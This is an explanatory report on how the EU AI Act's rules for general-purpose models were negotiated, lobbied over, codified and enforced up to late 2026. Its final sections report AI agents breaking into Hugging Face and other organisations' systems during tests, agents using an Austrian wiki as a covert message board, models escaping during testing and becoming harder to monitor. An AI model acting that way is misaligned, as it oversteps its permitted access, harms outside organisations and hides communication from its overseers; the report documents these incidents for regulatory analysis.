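Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to keep the models from producing illegal content, disclose that the output was AI-generated, and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data.

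Some campaigners wanted Parliament's text to go further. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, complained that it was much narrower than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems. The text would still have changed what developers did. Researchers at Stanford University compared existing models with the draft and found that developers rarely disclosed enough about data, computing power and the models themselves, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

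### What OpenAI and the large companies wanted

At their first meeting with Commission officials, in June 2022, OpenAI's staff said they feared the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent Brussels a seven-page paper, which Billy Perrigo obtained and published in TIME. According to his article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), OpenAI wanted legislators to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people might mistake its output for human work. It also wanted permission to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment, and exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check.

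Much of this happened. Parliament's text left out the amendment, and legislators added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. OpenAI's influence is hard to measure, because Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments about general-purpose systems and some members of Parliament agreed with them. A Commission official told Perrigo that OpenAI had not explained at the June meeting what good regulation would look like. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read the paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate".

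The paper does not strictly contradict Altman's later request to the US Senate. It concerned GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, while he asked for licences for systems more capable than those on sale in 2023. But his reaction to Parliament's draft is harder to reconcile with his testimony. On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, replied that there was no point in "attempting blackmail" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* reported that he had also said he had heard the draft would "get pulled back".

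Microsoft's requests differed even more between the US and the EU. In the US, it supported requiring developers to obtain a licence before training a powerful model. In papers for EU governments, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through freedom of information requests in Sweden, it wanted to exempt foundation models that were not yet on the market and delete the references to independent experts. This difference fits the pattern that Blumenthal had described at the Senate hearing. It can also be read more charitably, since Microsoft proposed licences only for a few very advanced models, while Article 28b covered all foundation models.

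Google wanted duties only for the most capable models, and only when someone used them for a high-risk purpose. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions, laid out like the table the negotiators worked from.

Corporate Europe Observatory also found that Members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 by mid-October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Of 97 meetings held by senior Commission officials, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. These figures show who had access to policymakers, but not whether the meetings changed anyone's position. The companies' own papers are better evidence of influence, because readers can compare their requests with the later drafts.

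### The Spanish presidency's tiers

The negotiators looked for a compromise that would spare smaller developers. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), the Commission suggested two tiers of rules at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023. The first would set good practices, such as documentation and testing, for foundation models in general, and the second would add duties, such as outside audits, for some of them. Spain, which then chaired the Council, turned this into a plan for the next trilogue, on 24 October.

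*Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a European AI Forum statement that the German developer Aleph Alpha also signed, describes the plan, under which all foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" models, which the law would identify by the computing power used in training, would also need testing by approved outside red-teamers. General-purpose systems with very many users would face further rules.

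The signatories rejected the compute threshold, arguing that a model's capabilities did not correlate with the number of operations. That claim is too strong, since models tend to improve as developers add computation. Their prediction that the threshold would need constant updating was sounder. They proposed dividing models into open and closed ones instead. A developer that published its model, an analysis of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have only the duties that applied to all models. Other developers would also face regular outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. But a developer could withhold business secrets and still count as open, so the exemption might have covered companies that disclosed little.

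Agreement seemed near after 24 October. Parliament had given up its demand for the same rules for every foundation model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. On 7 November, Spain proposed that the Commission alone should enforce certain duties on foundation models and have the power to demand access to a model, as Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reported.

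The talks broke down on 10 November, when larger member states tried to withdraw the tiered approach, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Parliament's negotiators left the room. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would then have given the Act a "0% or 10% chance" of passing.

### The French, German and Italian non-paper

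Eight days later, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper (an unofficial position paper) of about two pages. In it, they welcome the Act as a whole and accept rules for general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots. For the foundation models underneath these systems, they oppose "un-tested norms" and propose "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

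The phrase sounds contradictory, and the paper only partly resolves the contradiction. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document describing what a model can do and where it fails. The card might include the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security, but the developers' own best practices would determine the content. A card that reported a dangerous fault would therefore satisfy the requirement even if the developer had done nothing about it.

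A new AI governance body "could" write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would be able to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public. The critic Jascha Bareis overlooked these provisions when he wrote that the proposal involved no external check (Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*). He was right about penalties. Before a developer could face one, the following would have to happen:

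1. The developer breaks the transparency requirements of the code.
2. Others observe and report breaches repeatedly, and the developer still does not correct them.
3. An observation period ends, whose length the paper leaves open.
4. Someone analyses the failures and assesses the impact of possible remedies.
5. The authorities set up a system of sanctions, which the paper describes only as something that "could" follow.

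The last two steps might have taken years, as legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The paper linked future sanctions only to transparency, so breaches of the code's security provisions would not have led to any.

The three governments gave no reason in the paper for opposing two tiers. Euronews' *EU AI Act*, which carried a Reuters report, gave a reason for binding all providers. Rules that applied only to the large ones, most of them American, would appear to favour small European providers, but customers might then trust the small providers less and buy from their regulated rivals.

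The worry is reasonable, since a hospital choosing between two models may well prefer the one that an authority supervises. But the worry is hard to reconcile with the complaint that regulation would crush European start-ups, unless the rules for everyone are very light, as they were in the non-paper. A tiered law can also solve the problem by letting smaller firms volunteer for the stricter standard. The presidency's next draft did this by allowing a developer without a systemic-risk model to join the full code of practice.

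A member of Parliament's negotiating team called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*. Voss rejected it too, although he had opposed the high-risk label for ChatGPT in March. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Voss argued even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament wanted in the Act. By then the two camps agreed on much of what developers should disclose, but not on whether an authority could punish those that failed to do so.

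### Whether the risk lies in the application

France, Germany and Italy justified self-regulation by arguing that AI's risks come from how people use it, not from "the technology itself". IBM had made a similar argument to the US Senate. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology "if we want to play in the top AI ...". Under this approach, Meyer said, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powers it.

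There is a good case for regulating applications first, because a bank or hospital knows its own customers or patients and already answers to a regulator. Google compared rules for advanced models to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. The comparison can also support regulating the models themselves, since manufacturers crash-test a car before they know where its buyer will drive.

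The reply is that a company building on another developer's model has limited control over it. Suppose a firm with ten employees uses another company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm can submit the same application under a man's and a woman's name and compare the scores. It can also add filters, have a person review each decision, or switch to another model. But it can't inspect the training data to find out why the scores differ, and it usually can't retrain the model. If the developer later changes the model, the firm's test results may no longer hold.

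Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, added that the developers often have the bargaining power to shape the contract, so a small customer may be unable to negotiate for the information it needs. Bareis argued that the non-paper would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of small businesses and public agencies.

A single check by the developer can also be much cheaper than separate checks by every firm that uses the model. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 firms each spent €10,000 looking for the same security weakness, they would spend €10 million in total, and perhaps none of them could repair it. The developer could check thoroughly for €1 million and still save the firms most of their money. Each firm would still have to test its own product, but the saving grows with the number of firms that use the model.

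The three governments had partly anticipated this with model cards, which were meant to pass information down the chain. A good card would help the recruitment firm choose a model and know what to look for. But it would not oblige the developer to fix anything, and because there would be no sanctions at first, a developer could publish a poor card.

The American debate over licensing had already exposed another gap in rules on uses, since criminals ignore them. Open models widen this gap because once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Mistral did with its first model in September 2023, criminals may be able to use the model without going through any business on which the law could place a duty.

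European business groups disagreed on this. DigitalEurope, whose members include model developers, opposed two tiers, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. According to Stanford CRFM, Mistral had complained loudly about compliance costs. The centre asked developers to identify the expensive items and published its own estimate. It judged that most of the disclosures it proposed for all models would cost very little, because developers already collect the information. The estimate was rough, since it left out lawyers' fees and the centre could not estimate the cost of the stricter duties for high-impact models, but it was more detailed than the general complaints.

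### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Critics attributed the change in the French and German positions to two start-ups that hoped to compete with OpenAI. One of them, Mistral, had started in Paris that spring and raised €105 million four weeks later. Its adviser and main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron.

O had held the opposite view in office. At a conference in New York in 2022, he called for more regulation, even if that meant different frameworks in the EU and the United States, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). A year later he wrote that the draft Act effectively prohibited European language models. French senators criticised his new role as a conflict of interest. He may have changed his mind on the merits, since the 2023 draft covered foundation models and the Commission's original bill had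 not, but he also had a stake in a company the rules would affect.

There is some direct evidence of influence in France. Macron invited Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, wrote afterwards that it was the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next.

In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Wissing and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. The group LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models. The German government adopted that position. Aleph Alpha had also signed the October statement that accepted outside audits for closed models, so it asked for less regulation in private than it had accepted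 in public.

None of this proves that the start-ups wrote the non-paper, since both governments wanted a European competitor to the American companies and might have reached the same view without much prompting. But France had drafted duties for general-purpose systems eighteen months earlier, and one large change since then was that France now had a promising developer.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed the large companies lobbying less towards the end, once Mistral was making their case. A partnership announced two months after the deal on the Act is weak evidence of an earlier arrangement, since Microsoft and Mistral could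 both gain from lighter rules without coordinating.

### The turmoil at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, the day before the three governments circulated their non-paper. While employees threatened a mass resignation, supporters of binding law in Europe cited the crisis as an argument for it.

Benifei told Reuters, "We cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", in a report Fortune published as *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, pointed to the lack of transparency and Europe's dependence on a few influential companies. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in May, wrote that companies could not be trusted to regulate AI when their internal governance was so conflicted, and asked the EU not to gut the Act.

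For several days after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, nobody outside the company could tell who would run it. The dismissal was not evidence that OpenAI had broken a safety promise, and the board did not publicly blame a particular danger. But such promises depend on the people who run a company, while a statutory duty would have bound OpenAI under any chief executive.

### How each side used the other's example

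European opponents of strict rules feared that developers would choose the United States. In a June 2023 open letter that O helped initiate, about 150 companies warned of a "critical productivity gap between the two sides of the Atlantic". They expected the draft Act to burden foundation models with disproportionate costs and liability. At the time, American developers had no duty to report to the government and had not yet made their promises to the White House.

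By November the comparison had become less favourable to the opponents. Bareis pointed out that even the United States had dropped its hands-off policy, because Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers to report their safety tests. The non-paper was now laxer on penalties than American rules. A developer that wilfully refused to report under Biden's order risked prosecution, while a French or German developer that published no model card would at first have risked only bad publicity. But the order probably covered no model then in use, whereas the non-paper would have required model cards for every foundation model.

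The US government also tried to change the European text directly. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), it had made a late push against parts of the Council's version. In August 2023 it sent European policymakers a non-paper suggesting that the experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent. It was relying on voluntary commitments at home while helping to loosen binding rules abroad, and American companies would be among those most affected by those rules. In 2025, after the Act had become law, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice for general-purpose models, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

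Members of Congress who wanted to wait before regulating AI cited the EU as a warning. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, said in September 2023 that the EU had moved too fast. ChatGPT had exposed a gap in the Commission's bill, which partly supported his view. American supporters of regulation drew the opposite lesson, since the EU already had a bill to amend and Congress had none close to a vote. Marcus's appeal went further and treated the European law as something Americans needed too.

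No European duty on foundation models was yet in force and Biden's executive order was only a few weeks old, so both sides were comparing drafts and announcements. Nobody could show that a developer had relocated because of the Act or that an American promise had prevented an accident.

### The bridging codes

In 2023, officials on both sides of the Atlantic also started three projects to narrow the gap with voluntary codes, which could take effect before the Act did.

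The first was an EU-US code of conduct, which Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager and US secretary of state Antony Blinken announced on 31 May 2023 after a meeting of the two sides' Trade and Technology Council in Sweden. Vestager hoped for a draft within weeks and wanted other countries to join. The governments then took the idea to the G7, in which the EU also takes part, and no separate transatlantic code followed.

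The G7 published its code on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order. The code came from the Hiroshima process, which the group had begun under Japan's chairmanship, and lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. For example, they should test models before and after release, including through independent outsiders, publish reports on capabilities and limits, protect model weights, and mark AI-made content. This is close to what the companies had promised the White House in July, though the G7 also asked for safeguards for personal data and intellectual property. The code has no penalties. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they apply it, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but no authority verifies them.

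The third project was the Commission's AI Pact. Breton and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced it on 24 May 2023, the same day that Altman talked of leaving Europe. Companies would begin to apply parts of the Act before they had to. More than 100 had signed by September 2024, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta or Apple. The core pledges were modest. Companies would adopt a strategy for complying with the Act, list their systems that might be high-risk, and train staff.

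The Pact prepared companies for a law rather than replacing it, so Corporate Europe Observatory misread its purpose in seeing it as a return to the self-regulation that the industry had wanted from the start. The criticism applies more to the G7 code. The non-paper named the Hiroshima principles as a possible basis for its own codes of conduct, and so proposed to let a voluntary code replace the duties it was supposed to precede.

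### The deal of December 2023

A meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, but the Spanish presidency kept looking for a compromise, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government that an Act without foundation models "would be regarded as a historic failure". The same day, the presidency sent governments a new text, which the Council of the European Union described as containing "only very limited obligations".

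The text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", as a Commission draft had done. Every developer would have to evaluate and document its model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, and publish a summary of its training content. A model would be classed as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The developer of such a model would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from attack.

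Spain borrowed the idea of codes from the non-paper but changed their function. A developer could follow an approved code of practice to show that it met its legal duties. A developer that did not follow the code would still have those duties and would have to convince the Commission by other means that it met them. A footnote also kept the non-paper's idea of model cards, proposing to mention them as a way to document a model.

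The final trilogue began on 6 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models by early the next morning. Police use of AI, which had attracted much less attention in November, took longer to settle. The negotiators announced a deal on the whole Act late on 8 December.

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
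|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | Reduce a wide range of risks; document and register the model | Publish a model card | Document the model, inform customers, respect copyright, summarise training content |
| Stricter class for the strongest models | No | No | Yes, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Testing | With independent experts | Results may appear on the card | Evaluation and red-teaming for the stricter class |
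| Role of codes | Minor | Main instrument | A way to meet legal duties |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

Parliament won on the main principle that developers would have binding duties for the models themselves, enforced by the Commission. It also secured a threshold ten times lower than the one in Spain's November text. By outside estimates, GPT-4 fell between the two thresholds, so the higher one would not have covered it unless it had enough business users.

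In exchange, Parliament gave up most of what Article 28b would have required of ordinary models. Their developers did not have to reduce risks to democracy or the environment, or bring in independent experts. Corporate Europe Observatory called the result a major victory for the large technology companies. That description fits OpenAI poorly, because by the group's own account OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, was the only system above the threshold at the time. Google had wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models altogether, but they kept it. Microsoft came closer to its goal, having asked in October for rules on the most capable models alone.

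France, Germany and Italy lost on sanctions and on the two tiers, but the companies they had defended did well, avoiding the stricter tier at least for the models they had then. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was "fine" after significant improvements at the end. The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously in February 2024. By then Mensch had raised a new objection, that the Act should not force Mistral to disclose business secrets. How much a developer had to reveal would depend largely on documents that the Commission had not yet written.

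## The EU's rules and code of practice for general-purpose models

The deal of December 2023 became Regulation 2024/1689, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, set out in Articles 51 to 55, began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Article 56 provides for a code of practice that developers may follow to meet the duties.

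### From the compute threshold to the notification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The presumption would apply, for example, to an American developer's model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train and was sold in Europe.

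The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for a large training run long in advance, so the notification will often be due before training ends. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument. It publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

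The Commission can also place a model that stayed below the threshold in the stricter class. The criteria, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, include the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This power partly answers the objection that computation is a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3 would not be presumed to belong in the stricter class, but the Commission could still put such a model there. However, officials would have to discover the danger themselves, because the developer would have no duty to notify them. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new statute.

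Every developer of a general-purpose model, whatever its size, has the basic duties agreed in December 2023. It must document the model, give customers information about it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training content. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of free and open models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

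### The four duties for models with systemic risk

The developer in the example has four further duties under Article 55, the text of which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*:

- **Evaluation:** test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and document the tests.
- **Risk reduction:** assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
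- **Incidents:** keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- **Security:** protect the model and the machines that hold it.

Article 55 does not specify what test results a model must achieve, how much risk is acceptable, or how many days amount to undue delay. Legislators left such details to the code of practice, which is easier to revise than a statute.

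### Release without approval

Once the developer has done this work, the Act lets it release the model without a licence or a waiting period. Mark Warner's two bills in the US Senate, by contrast, would give officials at least 21 or 45 days with a model before release. If the developer has misjudged the risk, the Commission will usually have to intervene after customers already have the model.

The Commission is solely responsible for enforcing these rules, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out in *Obligations on providers of GPAI models under the EU AI Act* (2024). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's main powers.

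| Article | Power | What it could mean for the developer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Explain how it tested the model's hacking ability |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, directly or through outside experts | Give testers access to the model |
| 93 | Order compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Stop offering the model in the EU until it has better safeguards |
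| 101 | Impose a fine | Pay up to €600 million |

Before issuing an order, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. A European developer would therefore usually get more warning than Anthropic had before the American suspension of June 2026. The procedure works better for a badly documented model than for an urgent danger. A recall, like the withdrawal of a licence, would do little about copies of an open model.

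### Calculating the maximum fine

The largest possible fine for a developer is:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

For a developer with €20 billion of turnover, 3% is €600 million. Below €500 million of turnover, 3% is less than €15 million, so the €15 million figure applies. A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore owe 15% of it, a much larger share than the 3% the large developer faces.

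With the one-in-four chance of detection assumed earlier for the state laws, the expected cost of a €600 million fine is €150 million. That outweighs any smaller gain from a breach and is far more than the expected cost of the fines in California or New York. But €600 million is the maximum. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The developer can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

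A company can also be fined for refusing access to testers or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, even if it has not released a dangerous model. The possibility of a fine distinguishes the Commission's questions from those that journalists and academics sent to the signatories of the White House commitments.

### Who wrote the code of practice

Industry helped to draft the code, a form of co-regulation, but the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work. The title page of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Markus Anderljung, the first author of the white paper on licensing, among those responsible for the chapter on safety and security. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including developers, academics, civil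 society groups and representatives of member states, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

The drafters missed their deadline of May 2025 and published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the third, on safety and security, is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. On 1 August the Commission confirmed that following the code was an adequate way to meet the duties.

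### What the safety and security chapter requires

A signatory first writes a safety framework, much as Anthropic and OpenAI had done voluntarily since 2023. The framework must define risk tiers and the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The company chooses that point itself, but it must justify the choice, send the framework to the AI Office, and report later changes.

For each model, the signatory must examine at least four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also consider whether the model could cause other large-scale harm, for example to fundamental rights. The signatory tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with the limits it has set. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or withhold the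 model.

Signatories must normally include independent outside evaluators in the testing. A signatory may do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The office can ask questions about the report, but its approval is not required.

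The code also partly defines "undue delay". A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. Signatories must also protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and their own staff.

The obligation to hold back a model resembles the promise that Anthropic, which had signed the code, gave up in February 2026. Giving up that promise does not directly conflict with the code, because a company can comply while setting looser limits than it once promised. However, it would have to defend those limits to an authority and could not simply cite its rivals' behaviour. The code's strictness will depend heavily on whether the AI Office ever rejects a developer's limit as too high.

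### What signing brings

When it announced the code, the European Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other developers. Officials can focus on whether a signatory follows the code, and the Commission takes the signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not protect a company that breaks its commitments, because doing so may also breach Article 55.

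Under Article 55(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a company that refuses to sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission expects such a company to compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the differences, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. In practice, companies that reject the code are therefore still measured against it, although they can argue that another method works as well.

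### Who signed and why Meta refused

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Aleph Alpha, the German start-up that had lobbied against rules on models in 2023, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, saying that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. The European Commission notes on its page about the code that xAI must still show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

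Meta refused the whole code on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which more than 40 European companies had asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act. Mistral had signed that letter but accepted the code.

Refusing to sign the code did not exempt Meta from the law. Its Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the threshold. But Llama 3.1 has a grace period that newer models do not. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the rules become enforceable only in August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began.

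### Complaints that the code is too weak or too strict

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that industry had weakened the code. They complained that large developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups had far less chance to speak. Several politicians who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, objected to the March 2025 draft because it made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary.

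The drafts give these critics some support. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which officials could use to measure how well a company was keeping a commitment, and said the final version would not have them either. Without them, a company and the AI Office can more easily disagree about whether a test was good enough. The number of commitments on systemic risk also fell from 16 in that draft to ten in the final code, but this is weaker evidence because the drafters merged some of them. The final text gave the politicians part of what they wanted on fundamental rights. Signatories must consider risks to these rights, but only the four listed dangers always require a full assessment.

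Meta and the US government made the opposite complaint, that the code goes further than the Act. Outside testing is probably their best example. The code normally requires outside evaluators to take part, but Article 55 does not mention them, and the Act's preamble allows a developer to use internal testing. The code's defenders can reply that the Act demands state-of-the-art evaluation, and that a developer's own staff may miss or excuse a fault.

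A company may also decline to sign the code. Legally, a voluntary code cannot add to a statute, so Meta was free to propose internal tests and argue that they were adequate. Kaplan's complaint has more force in practice, because officials would judge Meta's alternative by comparing it with the code. The two complaints mostly concern different provisions, so both can be partly right. The drafters asked for more outside testing than the Act clearly requires, and for less attention to social harms than Parliament had wanted.

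### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

The companies that wanted a postponement got part of it a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force in late July 2026. It delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also added a ban on AI apps that create sexual images of people without their consent.

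Cornelißen points out that the amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's powers to enforce them. So, for a time, the Act is stricter towards model developers than towards most companies that use their models in sensitive settings. France, Germany and Italy had proposed nearly the reverse in 2023. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers can wait until the end of 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, but the developer of the underlying model must already have assessed its systemic risks.

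### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Cornelißen reported that requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which had not yet been in informal contact with the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

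The break-ins by AI agents that summer soon became the main test of the EU's rules. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

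OpenAI also filed an incident report after its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date could matter because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on 5 September.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. The office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026), which is evidence that a regulator cannot rely on voluntary disclosure alone. By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

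Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a fine or a restriction on any general-purpose model under the Act.

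### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission could win a case over the break-ins. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the models escaped during tests. Euronews identified this as the central doubt in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the exemption applies, the duties would not yet have begun when the damage occurred.

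The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It could also point to its 2025 guidelines, which treat everything a developer does after a large initial training run as part of the same model's life, so an unreleased version of a model already on sale might not count as a separate research project. People familiar with the preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

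The AI Act covers internal use more clearly than internal testing. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can put a model on the market by building it into its own AI system, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff use such a model in their daily work therefore has a weaker claim to the exemption than one still testing it.

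Timing may be another obstacle. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, its duties under the Act had applied for almost a year, but the article on fines did not take effect until 2 August. The company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened before then. A case about later conduct, such as a late report or an inadequate answer, would avoid this problem.

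Under a draft procedure from October, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Staffing may be a tighter constraint than time, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

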